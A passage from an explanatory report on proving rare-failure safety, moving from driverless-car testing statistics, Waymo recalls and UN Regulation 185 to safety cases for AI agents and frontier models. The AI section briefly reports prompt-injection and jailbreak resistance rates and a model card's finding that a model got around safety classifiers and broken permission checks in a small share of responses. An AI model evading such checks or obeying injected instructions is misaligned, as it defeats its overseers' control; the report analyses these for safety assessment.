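This partly answers Koopman's second case. One sighting can expose a whole family of failures, so a repair may apply much more widely than he assumed. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and describe the tail as "huge, but it is enumerable". They give no count of the failures Meteor has found, no crash or error rates before and after, and no estimate of how many kinds remain. The search also begins with failures on recorded driving, so it can't investigate a hazard that is missing from the recordings. Good-Turing can't fill the gap directly, because the failures that a search program finds aren't random draws from traffic.

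### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Generated worlds can supply hazards that are missing from the recordings. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, a program that generates an interactive scene as the car's cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) would record it. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet never observed. Engineers can ask in plain words for a tornado, an elephant or snow on a tropical street. They can also change the road layout, or replay a real drive with the car making a different choice.

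This removes the need to wait for a rare event, but someone still has to think of the event and request it. An engineer who can imagine an elephant may not think of a pedestrian holding on to a signpost. A program could generate requests at random, but a random scene often has no known correct response. Koopman expects generated data to help with some new combinations but doubts that it will be enough, because the generator has statistical limits of its own.

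Having a scene in a simulator also doesn't mean the car can handle it. Waymo's February announcement included a simulated flooded cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to drive through, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The software may still have handled the simulated scene, since a quiet cul-de-sac and a fast road are different tests.

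### Slowing down, stopping and calling for help

The flood recall is relevant to another reply, that a car can respond safely to a situation it doesn't understand. It can slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant, a person who sees the car's camera images and advises it. Slowing down reduces the harm in most collisions and gives more time to respond. But slowing down doesn't help if the car keeps going into deep water, and stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger.

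Koopman considers remote assistance the most promising reply, and thinks robotaxis are not yet viable without it except under tightly limited conditions. He reads the companies' reliance on it as an admission that they can't train for every rare case. For it to work, he sets four conditions:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
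- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, and at 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten.
- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car often can't catch them. If it isn't sure whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers "green", it may drive into the junction.

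Suppose, as an invented example, that the car asks for help in 90% of dangerous surprises, the assistant understands the scene in 95% of those calls, has the time and control to act in 90% of the remaining cases, and then gives the right answer 98% of the time. Remote help then resolves 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 75% of the surprises, so the distance between unsafe ones rises from 1 million miles to about 4 million. Unlike the gain from repairs, this gain doesn't depend on the number of kinds of surprise, but the weakest condition limits it. If the car recognised only half of the surprises, even perfect assistants could at most double the distance.

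Koopman also warns that many cars may need help at once. Suppose 12 assistants comfortably serve a fleet on a normal day, and each call takes a minute. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and 300 cars call at the same time, the last one waits about 25 minutes.

He concludes that developers will never catch every rare case and only have to catch enough for the public to accept the residual risk. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He bases this estimate on incidents in the news, not a calculation, and fleet-wide crash rates may support a more favourable one. The incidents are still worth examining because they show whether the scenarios were really unforeseeable.

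### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

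Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

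The violations continued. On 19 December, according to Education Week (2026), a Waymo car in Austin moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), another car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The board later added an incident from 25 March, reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from that month about a failed attempt by the Austin school district to help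 train the cars.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). A later improvement may explain this, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation usually depends on a bus camera and a police report.

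The school bus scenario was foreseeable. It is common, with American drivers illegally passing stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to survey figures in Education Week. Traffic law describes it exactly, and Waymo had written software for it. Waymo seems to have known about the scenario but given it too little weight, although the recall filing does not show how much weight it gave such scenes in testing. A difficulty-weighted test would probably have given them little, because any attentive driver can handle a stopped bus on a clear morning. The reason to test them heavily is the severity of the possible harm, since a child who steps out could be killed.

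The incident on 12 January was a different kind of failure. The car would have passed a test on its own, because it stopped and contacted the remote staff. The developer would have had to include the remote staff in the test to find this fault.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo had even more warning about construction on freeways. The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's July filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the third comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

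| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, a car passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return on 25 June |
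| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's ban |

Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo noted that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything.

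By November, freeway construction zones were a foreseeable scenario. Some of the closures were planned in advance, and ISO 34503's vocabulary includes temporary structures. The newsletter article *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo had also prepared for freeways by generating many variations of synthetic scenarios and agreeing protocols with the highway patrol. The exact arrangement of cones, signs and traffic may still have been new each time, and a coverage table that only marks "construction zone" as covered would not show that variety.

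The two sets of failures have similar causes. In May, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. At the school buses, it prioritised keeping out of the way over staying still. Each time, two sensible rules conflicted in an ordinary setting. This fits Koopman's point about combinations, but conflicts between rules are much easier to list than traffic situations. A planner with 30 such priorities has only 435 pairs of them, and a developer could build tests for every pair that can conflict. Engineers could rerun them after each software release, which might have caught the change of August 2025.

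These incidents don't show whether the tail of rare scenarios is short or long. Repeated failures in familiar places attract cameras, police and regulators, while a one-off failure of an unnamed kind may never reach a recall filing. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that every driving mistake not caused by faulty equipment is one by definition. Under that definition, a car that fails 24 times at the same kind of lane closure adds 24 edge-case incidents, all of one kind.

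On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, a problem it had no permanent repair for, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, which removes the scenario from the ODD. A second recall that day followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it has to provide evidence that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". It can test construction zones and emergency vehicles from a list of scenarios, but for the other situations it will also need evidence of how the cars behave in scenarios that are not on the list.

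## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

A manufacturer that has scored, weighted and counted its scenarios still needs a limit to compare the results with. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise from the limits of a design, distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the validation target. The acceptance criterion is the tolerable level of risk, such as one failure in 10 million kilometres. The validation target is the test result that lets the manufacturer argue that the system meets the criterion, such as 30 million kilometres without a failure.

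### From a human benchmark to a test distance

The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver doesn't react. The hazard is that the system brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. Betschinske and colleagues, a team from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, set out the calculation step by step. It starts from how far people drive between rear-end collisions:

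benchmark distance = distance driven in a year / rear-end collisions in that year

In an example with invented figures, drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 120,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million kilometres. The manufacturer then applies a safety factor to set a stricter limit than this benchmark. With a factor of two, the acceptance criterion is one unintended braking per 10 million kilometres. The standard also allows a correction for collisions in which the driver ahead had a good reason to brake.

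To turn this rate into a test, the standard assumes a Poisson model, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing none over a given distance is then e^(−rate × distance). Setting this equal to α, the accepted chance that an unsafe system passes by luck, gives

test distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

For α = 0.05, the distance is 3.0 × 10 million = 30 million kilometres, which is the 3/n rule in another form. The manufacturer must also show that the test routes cover the relevant conditions.

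A system fails the test after a single unintended braking, and the manufacturer may not keep driving until the average improves. A test that allows one event requires 47.4 million kilometres, and the manufacturer must choose it before starting. If the manufacturer could extend the 30-million-kilometre test to 47.4 million after one event, a system exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

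Systems that meet the criterion often fail the test too. A system that brakes wrongly half as often as the criterion allows has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million kilometres without doing so, and one that brakes wrongly a tenth as often as allowed has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore needs either a system that is much better than the criterion requires or a longer test that permits some wrongful braking.

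The benchmark is strict because it counts every unintended braking as a collision, although usually nobody is close behind. But it is also lenient because, before the safety factor is applied, it lets the system cause as many rear-end collisions as people do, even though the system won't prevent all the ones people cause.

### Ways to shorten the drive

The manufacturer can correct for the first of these. Suppose another car is close behind in one unintended braking in five, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases. Then only one unintended braking in 50 causes a collision. The acceptable rate of unintended braking rises to one per 200,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls from 30 million kilometres to 600,000. But any error in the one-in-50 estimate makes the acceptable rate wrong by the same factor. If the true figure is one in ten, the test is five times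 too short.

Redundancy can also reduce the testing needed. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and do so independently, both miss it once in a million times. But if one in 100 of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the radar miss, both miss it about once in 100,000 times. Most of the reduction in testing therefore depends on showing that the two sensors don't share causes of failure.

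Betschinske and colleagues rated ten such approaches on four criteria: whether the reduction in testing can be calculated, how much the approach threatens the result's validity, what is still missing before anyone can use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They call the ratings subjective. Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, paid for the work. The table gives five of the ten. "Good" is always favourable, so "good" for threats means few threats.

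| Approach | Saving can be calculated | Threats to validity | Missing links | Needs no internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion, as in the one-in-50 example | Good | Neutral to good | Good | Good |
| Accepting less certainty | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
| Virtual field test | Good | Neutral | Poor | Poor |
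| Scenario-based testing | Neutral to good | Neutral | Neutral | Poor to good |

In the review, scenario-based testing is promising but unfinished. It has a neutral rating for threats, meaning that some assumptions are not fully validated, though with limited effect, and a neutral rating for missing links, meaning that more data or decisions about the method are still needed. Splitting the criterion scores best of the ten approaches, but none of them can fully replace field tests.

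The industry has not agreed on how much road testing that leaves. According to the review, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggests that Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away, need about as much road testing as current driver assistance. The standard's derivation, applied to those systems, gives a distance too long for anyone to drive. The draft's amount therefore seems to be based more on what is practical than on what the calculation requires.

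### Adding up the cut-in evidence

The cut-in example shows what field tests contribute. The earlier parts of the example supply three terms, one each for severe cut-ins, ordinary cut-ins, and kinds of cut-in that nobody has recorded.

| Cut-ins | Crashes per 100,000 cut-ins | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, of known kinds | 1 | Estimate: one cut-in in 1,000 is severe, and the car crashes in 1% of those |
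| Ordinary, of known kinds | At most 1 | 95% upper bound: 300,000 simulated runs without a crash |
| Of unseen kinds | 40 | Part guess: an estimated 0.4% of cut-ins, with an assumed failure rate of 10% |
| Total | 42 | |

The assumed 10% failure rate in unseen kinds of scenario accounts for 40 of the 42. The total would be 6 if the car failed in 1% of those kinds, and 202 if it failed in half of them. Running another million severe cut-ins would barely change the total.

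The total also has no confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues quote an ISO 21448 rule that the chances of error add up when separate results are combined, so two bounds at 95% give a combined confidence of at least 90%. The severe term could become a bound in the same way, at about 1.2 crashes instead of 1. But nobody measured the 10%, so this calculation can't include it.

If the limit is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, crashes in severe cut-ins alone reach it, and the developer has to improve the car. If the limit is ten crashes per 100,000, the decision depends on the guess about unseen kinds of cut-in, because the car meets the limit only if it fails in no more than 2% of them.

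Road driving can put an upper bound on the share of unseen kinds of cut-in in which the car fails, which was guessed to be 10%. Suppose test cars with safety drivers have driven 10,000 hours in ordinary traffic without a crash, and the safety drivers never had to prevent one. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, that is 47,000 cut-ins. If the 10% guess were right, the test cars would have had about 20 crashes. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6.4 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins of all kinds, including kinds nobody has listed, so the car fails in at most about 1.6% of unseen kinds. This is enough to meet a limit of ten crashes per 100,000 cut-ins, but showing a rate of one per 100,000 this way would take about 64,000 hours without a crash.

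This ceiling could not have come from simulated runs, because they contain only known kinds of cut-in. It applies only to conditions like those the test cars drove in.

### Joining the figures to other evidence

The severe and ordinary terms depend on the simulated car braking like the real one, the 0.4% depends on where the recordings came from, and the 10,000 hours depend on accurate records of what the safety drivers did. A safety case sets out these dependencies by breaking the top claim, for example that cut-ins add no unreasonable risk, into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. If track tests later show that the simulated car brakes better than the real one, a reader can see which figures are no longer reliable.

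*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Industry standards define risk as unreasonable when society would find it unacceptable in the context, so the claim leaves room for moral judgement. Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the design of the hardware and software, from how the car drives, or from running the service. The case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including the remote assistance that failed at the Austin school bus in January 2026.

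Waymo's reviewers then check whether the smaller claims add up to the top one and whether each piece of evidence is credible, and afterwards whether the company has put the described processes into practice. This is partly a response to the criticism, which Favarò and colleagues trace to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that companies write safety cases after the fact to make their products look good. Publishing the method helps answer that criticism, but an outsider would still need the evidence itself to judge whether the case holds.

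*Safe to Deploy* presents twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new cities or introduces new vehicle models. Waymo uses them to check that the system meets its requirements, performs well in the places where it will drive and keeps known risks under control, and that monitoring is in place to catch new risks. A steering committee and a safety board review the results against risk targets that Waymo sets beforehand. Waymo uses several criteria because it thinks no single measure is enough, and it acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to make the case for deployment.

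Using twelve criteria makes it harder for one good score to hide a weakness, but the decision then depends more on the judgment of the people who weigh them, who at Waymo are the company's own staff. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described readiness reviews in 2020, yet the company's August 2025 software release introduced the school-bus fault. Reviewers can miss a fault if none of the tests they consider would reveal it.

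### Starting from what an assessor already believes

Littlewood and Strigini's argument leaves open how much credit an assessor should give to prior grounds for confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

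For the cut-in car, suppose the claim is a failure probability of at most *b* = 1 in 100,000. From the design and the scenario tests, the assessor already has a confidence θ that it is no more than ε = 1 in a million. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is either exactly ε or just above *b*, where the car is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record. After *n* cut-ins without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

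θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

| Prior confidence in one in a million | Failure-free cut-ins needed for 95% confidence in one in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | none |

The 3/n rule needs 300,000. A prior confidence of 80% cuts the required driving by over 40%, but a prior confidence of 50% increases it because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor left open. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that a fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test distance to a feasible level. But as the last row shows, an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no road evidence at all, so the safety argument then depends on whether the prior is justified. This is probably why the Darmstadt ratings for Bayesian statistics range from poor to good.

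The prior belief must also concern a much lower failure rate than the one claimed. If the assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than the claimed one in 100,000, then in the worst case the true value is either exactly that or slightly above it. A record without failures is equally likely under both values, so the assessor's confidence stays at 80% however far the car drives.

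The calculation assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this assumption and finds, surprisingly, that under some prior beliefs, confidence in a low failure rate can approach certainty only if some tests fail. This may be because a record without failures could come from tests that all repeat one another, whereas scattered failures show that the tests vary.

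Some of the prior evidence may come from another city. In a worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) counts a car's failure-free scenarios from its old domain as evidence for the new one, on the belief that the new domain is no harsher. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of the new domain and 14% of the old. A thousand old scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 new ones. If the car has also completed 200 scenarios in the new domain without failure, adding the thousand old ones raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. A move from Phoenix to a snowy city would not qualify, because there would be no grounds for believing that the new domain is no harsher.

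A company can also deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company uses each stage's safe operation to justify the next. If the car crashes in at most one cut-in in 100,000, twenty cars that each drive ten hours a day would have at most 0.28 cut-in crashes a month on average. A thousand cars would have up to 14. If that bound is too low, fewer people are hurt before the company finds out if it starts with twenty cars. The people who share the road with those cars still bear the risk while the company gathers evidence.

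### What UN Regulation No. 185 asks for

The rules that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 leave these choices largely to manufacturers and approval authorities. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, and a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement.

Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, not yet law, according to a treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, and it would enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027. A party can also accept the regulation but delay applying it.

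Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on coverage. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so its quotations are more useful than its commentary. As quoted there, the main provisions are:

- **Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a).** The manufacturer's test plans must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".
- **Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2.** The assessor checks whether the "combined coverage" of simulation, track and road tests "is sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims".
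- **Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g).** The test evidence must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including at and beyond the edges of the ODD.
- **Annex 7.** A manufacturer can measure coverage on the scenarios that go into the tests and on the driving skills that the system shows in them.

None of these passages sets a percentage. The manufacturer proposes both the measure and the target, so the developer with the 100 cells could offer 66%, 98.9% or 42.6% for the same tests and would have to defend the choice. Road tests are one of the three sources that the assessor has to combine, so the quoted paragraphs don't go as far as Foretellix's reading that miles driven are not evidence.

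The authority that grants the approval judges what is "reasonable". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary, explains that a type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and that regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis. At a session in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also bind authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that they bind only the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Countries under the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's judgment of what is "reasonable" can allow cars onto the roads of many countries. Unless the authorities agree on how to judge this, a manufacturer might look for the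 most lenient one.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance lets assessors tell a manufacturer which situations its tests missed and ask for more evidence. They can also vary a test's starting conditions or parameter ranges to see whether the manufacturer's results were representative. In the cut-in case, an assessor could rerun the manufacturer's scenarios with gaps a few metres shorter, which would expose a system that passes only the exact cases its developer chose.

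GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain para. 7.3.2.14* (2026) summarises new wording on scenario selection that the European Commission proposed in April. The manufacturer would explain its choice of scenarios and justify how many it ran, but the proposal removed references to statistical methods for setting sample sizes. Different systems need different numbers of scenarios, but the 3/n rule applies to all of them. An assessor who doesn't ask for it may accept 200 clean runs as support for a failure rate too low for 200 runs to demonstrate.

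The benchmark is also open to interpretation. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and under a draft explanation listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that two earlier sets of rules, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's 2022 rules, both took human driving as the baseline, but only the European rules tied it to the system's ODD. Without that tie, a manufacturer could compare a car that drives only on motorways, where crashes per mile are relatively rare, with people driving on all roads.

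Work on the text continues. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom submitted a paper for an October meeting listing requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A new workshop on applying the rules held its first session on 15 October.

### How companies decide now

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who work on testing automated driving, at nine companies in six countries. The companies follow a broadly similar process. They run scenarios in simulation, add real hardware, then test on tracks and public roads, and they return to simulation when the software changes. The interviewees named many measures, including collisions, scenario coverage, success rates, interventions and comfort, but described different criteria for deciding when a stage of testing was complete.

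Judging whether evidence is comprehensive and convincing was a recurring weakness. Song and colleagues conclude that important gaps remain there, although companies had partial answers to several other problems. The study is small, and seven of the nine interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common the problem is. Its conclusion is consistent with Waymo's admission that the industry lacks an agreed approach. A regulation that lets each manufacturer set its own target won't create an agreed approach by itself.

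Two interviewees also said that when a car fails an external certification test, engineers find the cause, correct it and try again. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the statistical evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a car just outside the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the repairs don't make it safer, three attempts give it a 14% chance of passing. An assessor therefore needs the record of failed attempts as well as the pass.

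## Making the claim for AI agents

The developer of the online shop's refund agent could use most of the method applied to the cut-in car. Testing is easier in one respect because the agent works entirely in software. The developer can test it on an exact copy of the shop's order and payment systems, whereas a driving simulator only imitates brakes and wet roads. Other parts of the method work less well for the agent.

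| | Driverless car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Recordings of traffic exist before the car does | Logs cover earlier agents, and users ask for different things as agents improve |
| Definition of harm | Collisions and injuries, graded on shared scales | Each company's own policy |
| Independence of failures | Cars share software but don't copy one another | Agents share a model and may also read one another's work |
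| People looking for failures | Rare, since most road users want to avoid a crash | Some users try again and again |
| Speed of change | Regular updates to one driving service | New models every few weeks, often with new tools |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, illustrates the first two rows. Its main measure for risky conversations is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI cautions against comparing most scores with those in its earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and test sets change. It also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. As with a crash rate in severe cut-ins, estimating the overall risk also requires the exposure, meaning how often such cases occur. OpenAI could estimate this exposure from its traffic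 logs, which would make the scores much more useful for a claim about harm.

A model that resists almost every attack can still fail against a persistent attacker. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions hidden in other people's content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI therefore also reports a stricter score, which counts a success only if the model withstands all *n* attacks. This score is more suitable for claims about attackers than the average, which suits claims about ordinary customers.

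New models also come out before much evidence has accumulated about the old ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and changes models after seven weeks. Even if the agent had no failures in those 7,000 refunds, the 3/n rule would only support a claim that its failure rate is below about one in 2,300, and the shop would have to start counting again with the new model.

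### Inability and reliability

Developers make two different claims about agents. An inability claim, which failed tests support, is that an agent can't do something dangerous because it fails at easier tasks. A reliability claim, which passed tests support, is that the agent behaves acceptably across the work it will be given.

Reliability claims and inability claims both depend on the assumption that an agent able to do a harder task can also do an easier one. To support a reliability claim, evaluators infer success at everyday work from success on hard tests. To support an inability claim, they infer failure at the dangerous task from failure at an easier one.

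The inference to an inability claim is soundest when the test is a necessary step of the dangerous task. If a cyberattack requires finding a flaw in a program, and the agent finds it in at most 1% of attempts, the agent can complete the attack in at most 1% of attempts. The inference is much weaker if the test is easier only in the sense that people finish it faster. Agents that manage long software tasks failed most of OSWORLD 2.0's much shorter office tasks, so failure at a short office task would be weak evidence that an agent can't complete a long hacking task.

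Even when the order of difficulty is right, an inability claim can also fail for other reasons. The testers may have prompted the agent badly, or users may later give it better tools. Users may also make many more attempts than the testers did. If an agent fails all 300 test attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 1%, and at that rate someone who tries 1,000 times is nearly certain to succeed at least once.

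A reliability claim rests on the strong assumption that the order of difficulty holds across all of the agent's work. The order did not hold for several of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested, and an agent might settle a complicated dispute correctly and then refund the wrong one of two similar orders. The developer therefore also needs to test easy cases and collect exposure data. An inability claim doesn't require exposure data, only a dangerous task and the steps involved in it. This probably helps explain why AI companies relied on inability claims first.

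### How the inability argument lost ground

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe: that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent the harm, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

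*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans and colleagues, worked out the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to serious harm. The developer then derives proxy tasks from each of these risks to stand in for the real attack, decides how to run them, and connects the results to the main claim. The weak point is the link between the proxy tasks and the real attack, but the template at least requires the developer to state that link.

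*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but that this argument would eventually fail if capabilities kept growing quickly, because models would cross the thresholds. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer make the argument for cyberattacks. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical", its top level of cyber capability, but in 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". An inability claim fails as soon as tests stop supporting it, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

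OpenAI then concluded that Astra does meet the threshold. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The case for releasing Astra now rests on its training to refuse harmful requests, tests of its behavior, safeguards around it and monitoring. This case depends on claims that the model or the safeguards are reliable. Since updating the system card, OpenAI also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

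Anthropic has continued to make some inability claims by applying them to a higher threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. This is a better argument than a low average score because it identifies what the model fails at. But it has to be made again for every model, and it no longer works once a model overcomes those weaknesses.

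The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. The new definitions may be better, but a reader comparing reports has to check whether a model is still below the old threshold or only below the new one.

A test that has become too easy also can't support an inability claim. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. That is a fair description of the test, but it means the test doesn't support the inability claim.

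Anthropic divides its argument about the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions into eight claims. One is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the analysis has not missed an important route to harm. This is as hard to prove as a manufacturer's claim that its list of traffic scenarios omits nothing important. Anthropic had estimated the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low", but raised that estimate to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

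The Fable 5.1 card also reports that when Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company, it found the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If the company monitored a million responses a day, that could still mean nearly 100 cases daily, and the figure excludes any that monitoring missed. Outside testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. That supports an inability claim about AI research, but it doesn't show how reliably the model behaves.

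### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A reliability claim for a widely used model must cover far more requests than anyone can test. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 test requests without a failure are compatible with up to 300 failures in the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same 1,000 requests.

A model's responses to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses in one attempt might produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it either by sampling many responses or, with less compute, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A test of 1,000 requests then gives a probability for each request rather than only a pass, even when nothing went wrong.

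Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, which de Gelder and Op den Camp used for cut-ins, suggests a pattern for these:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

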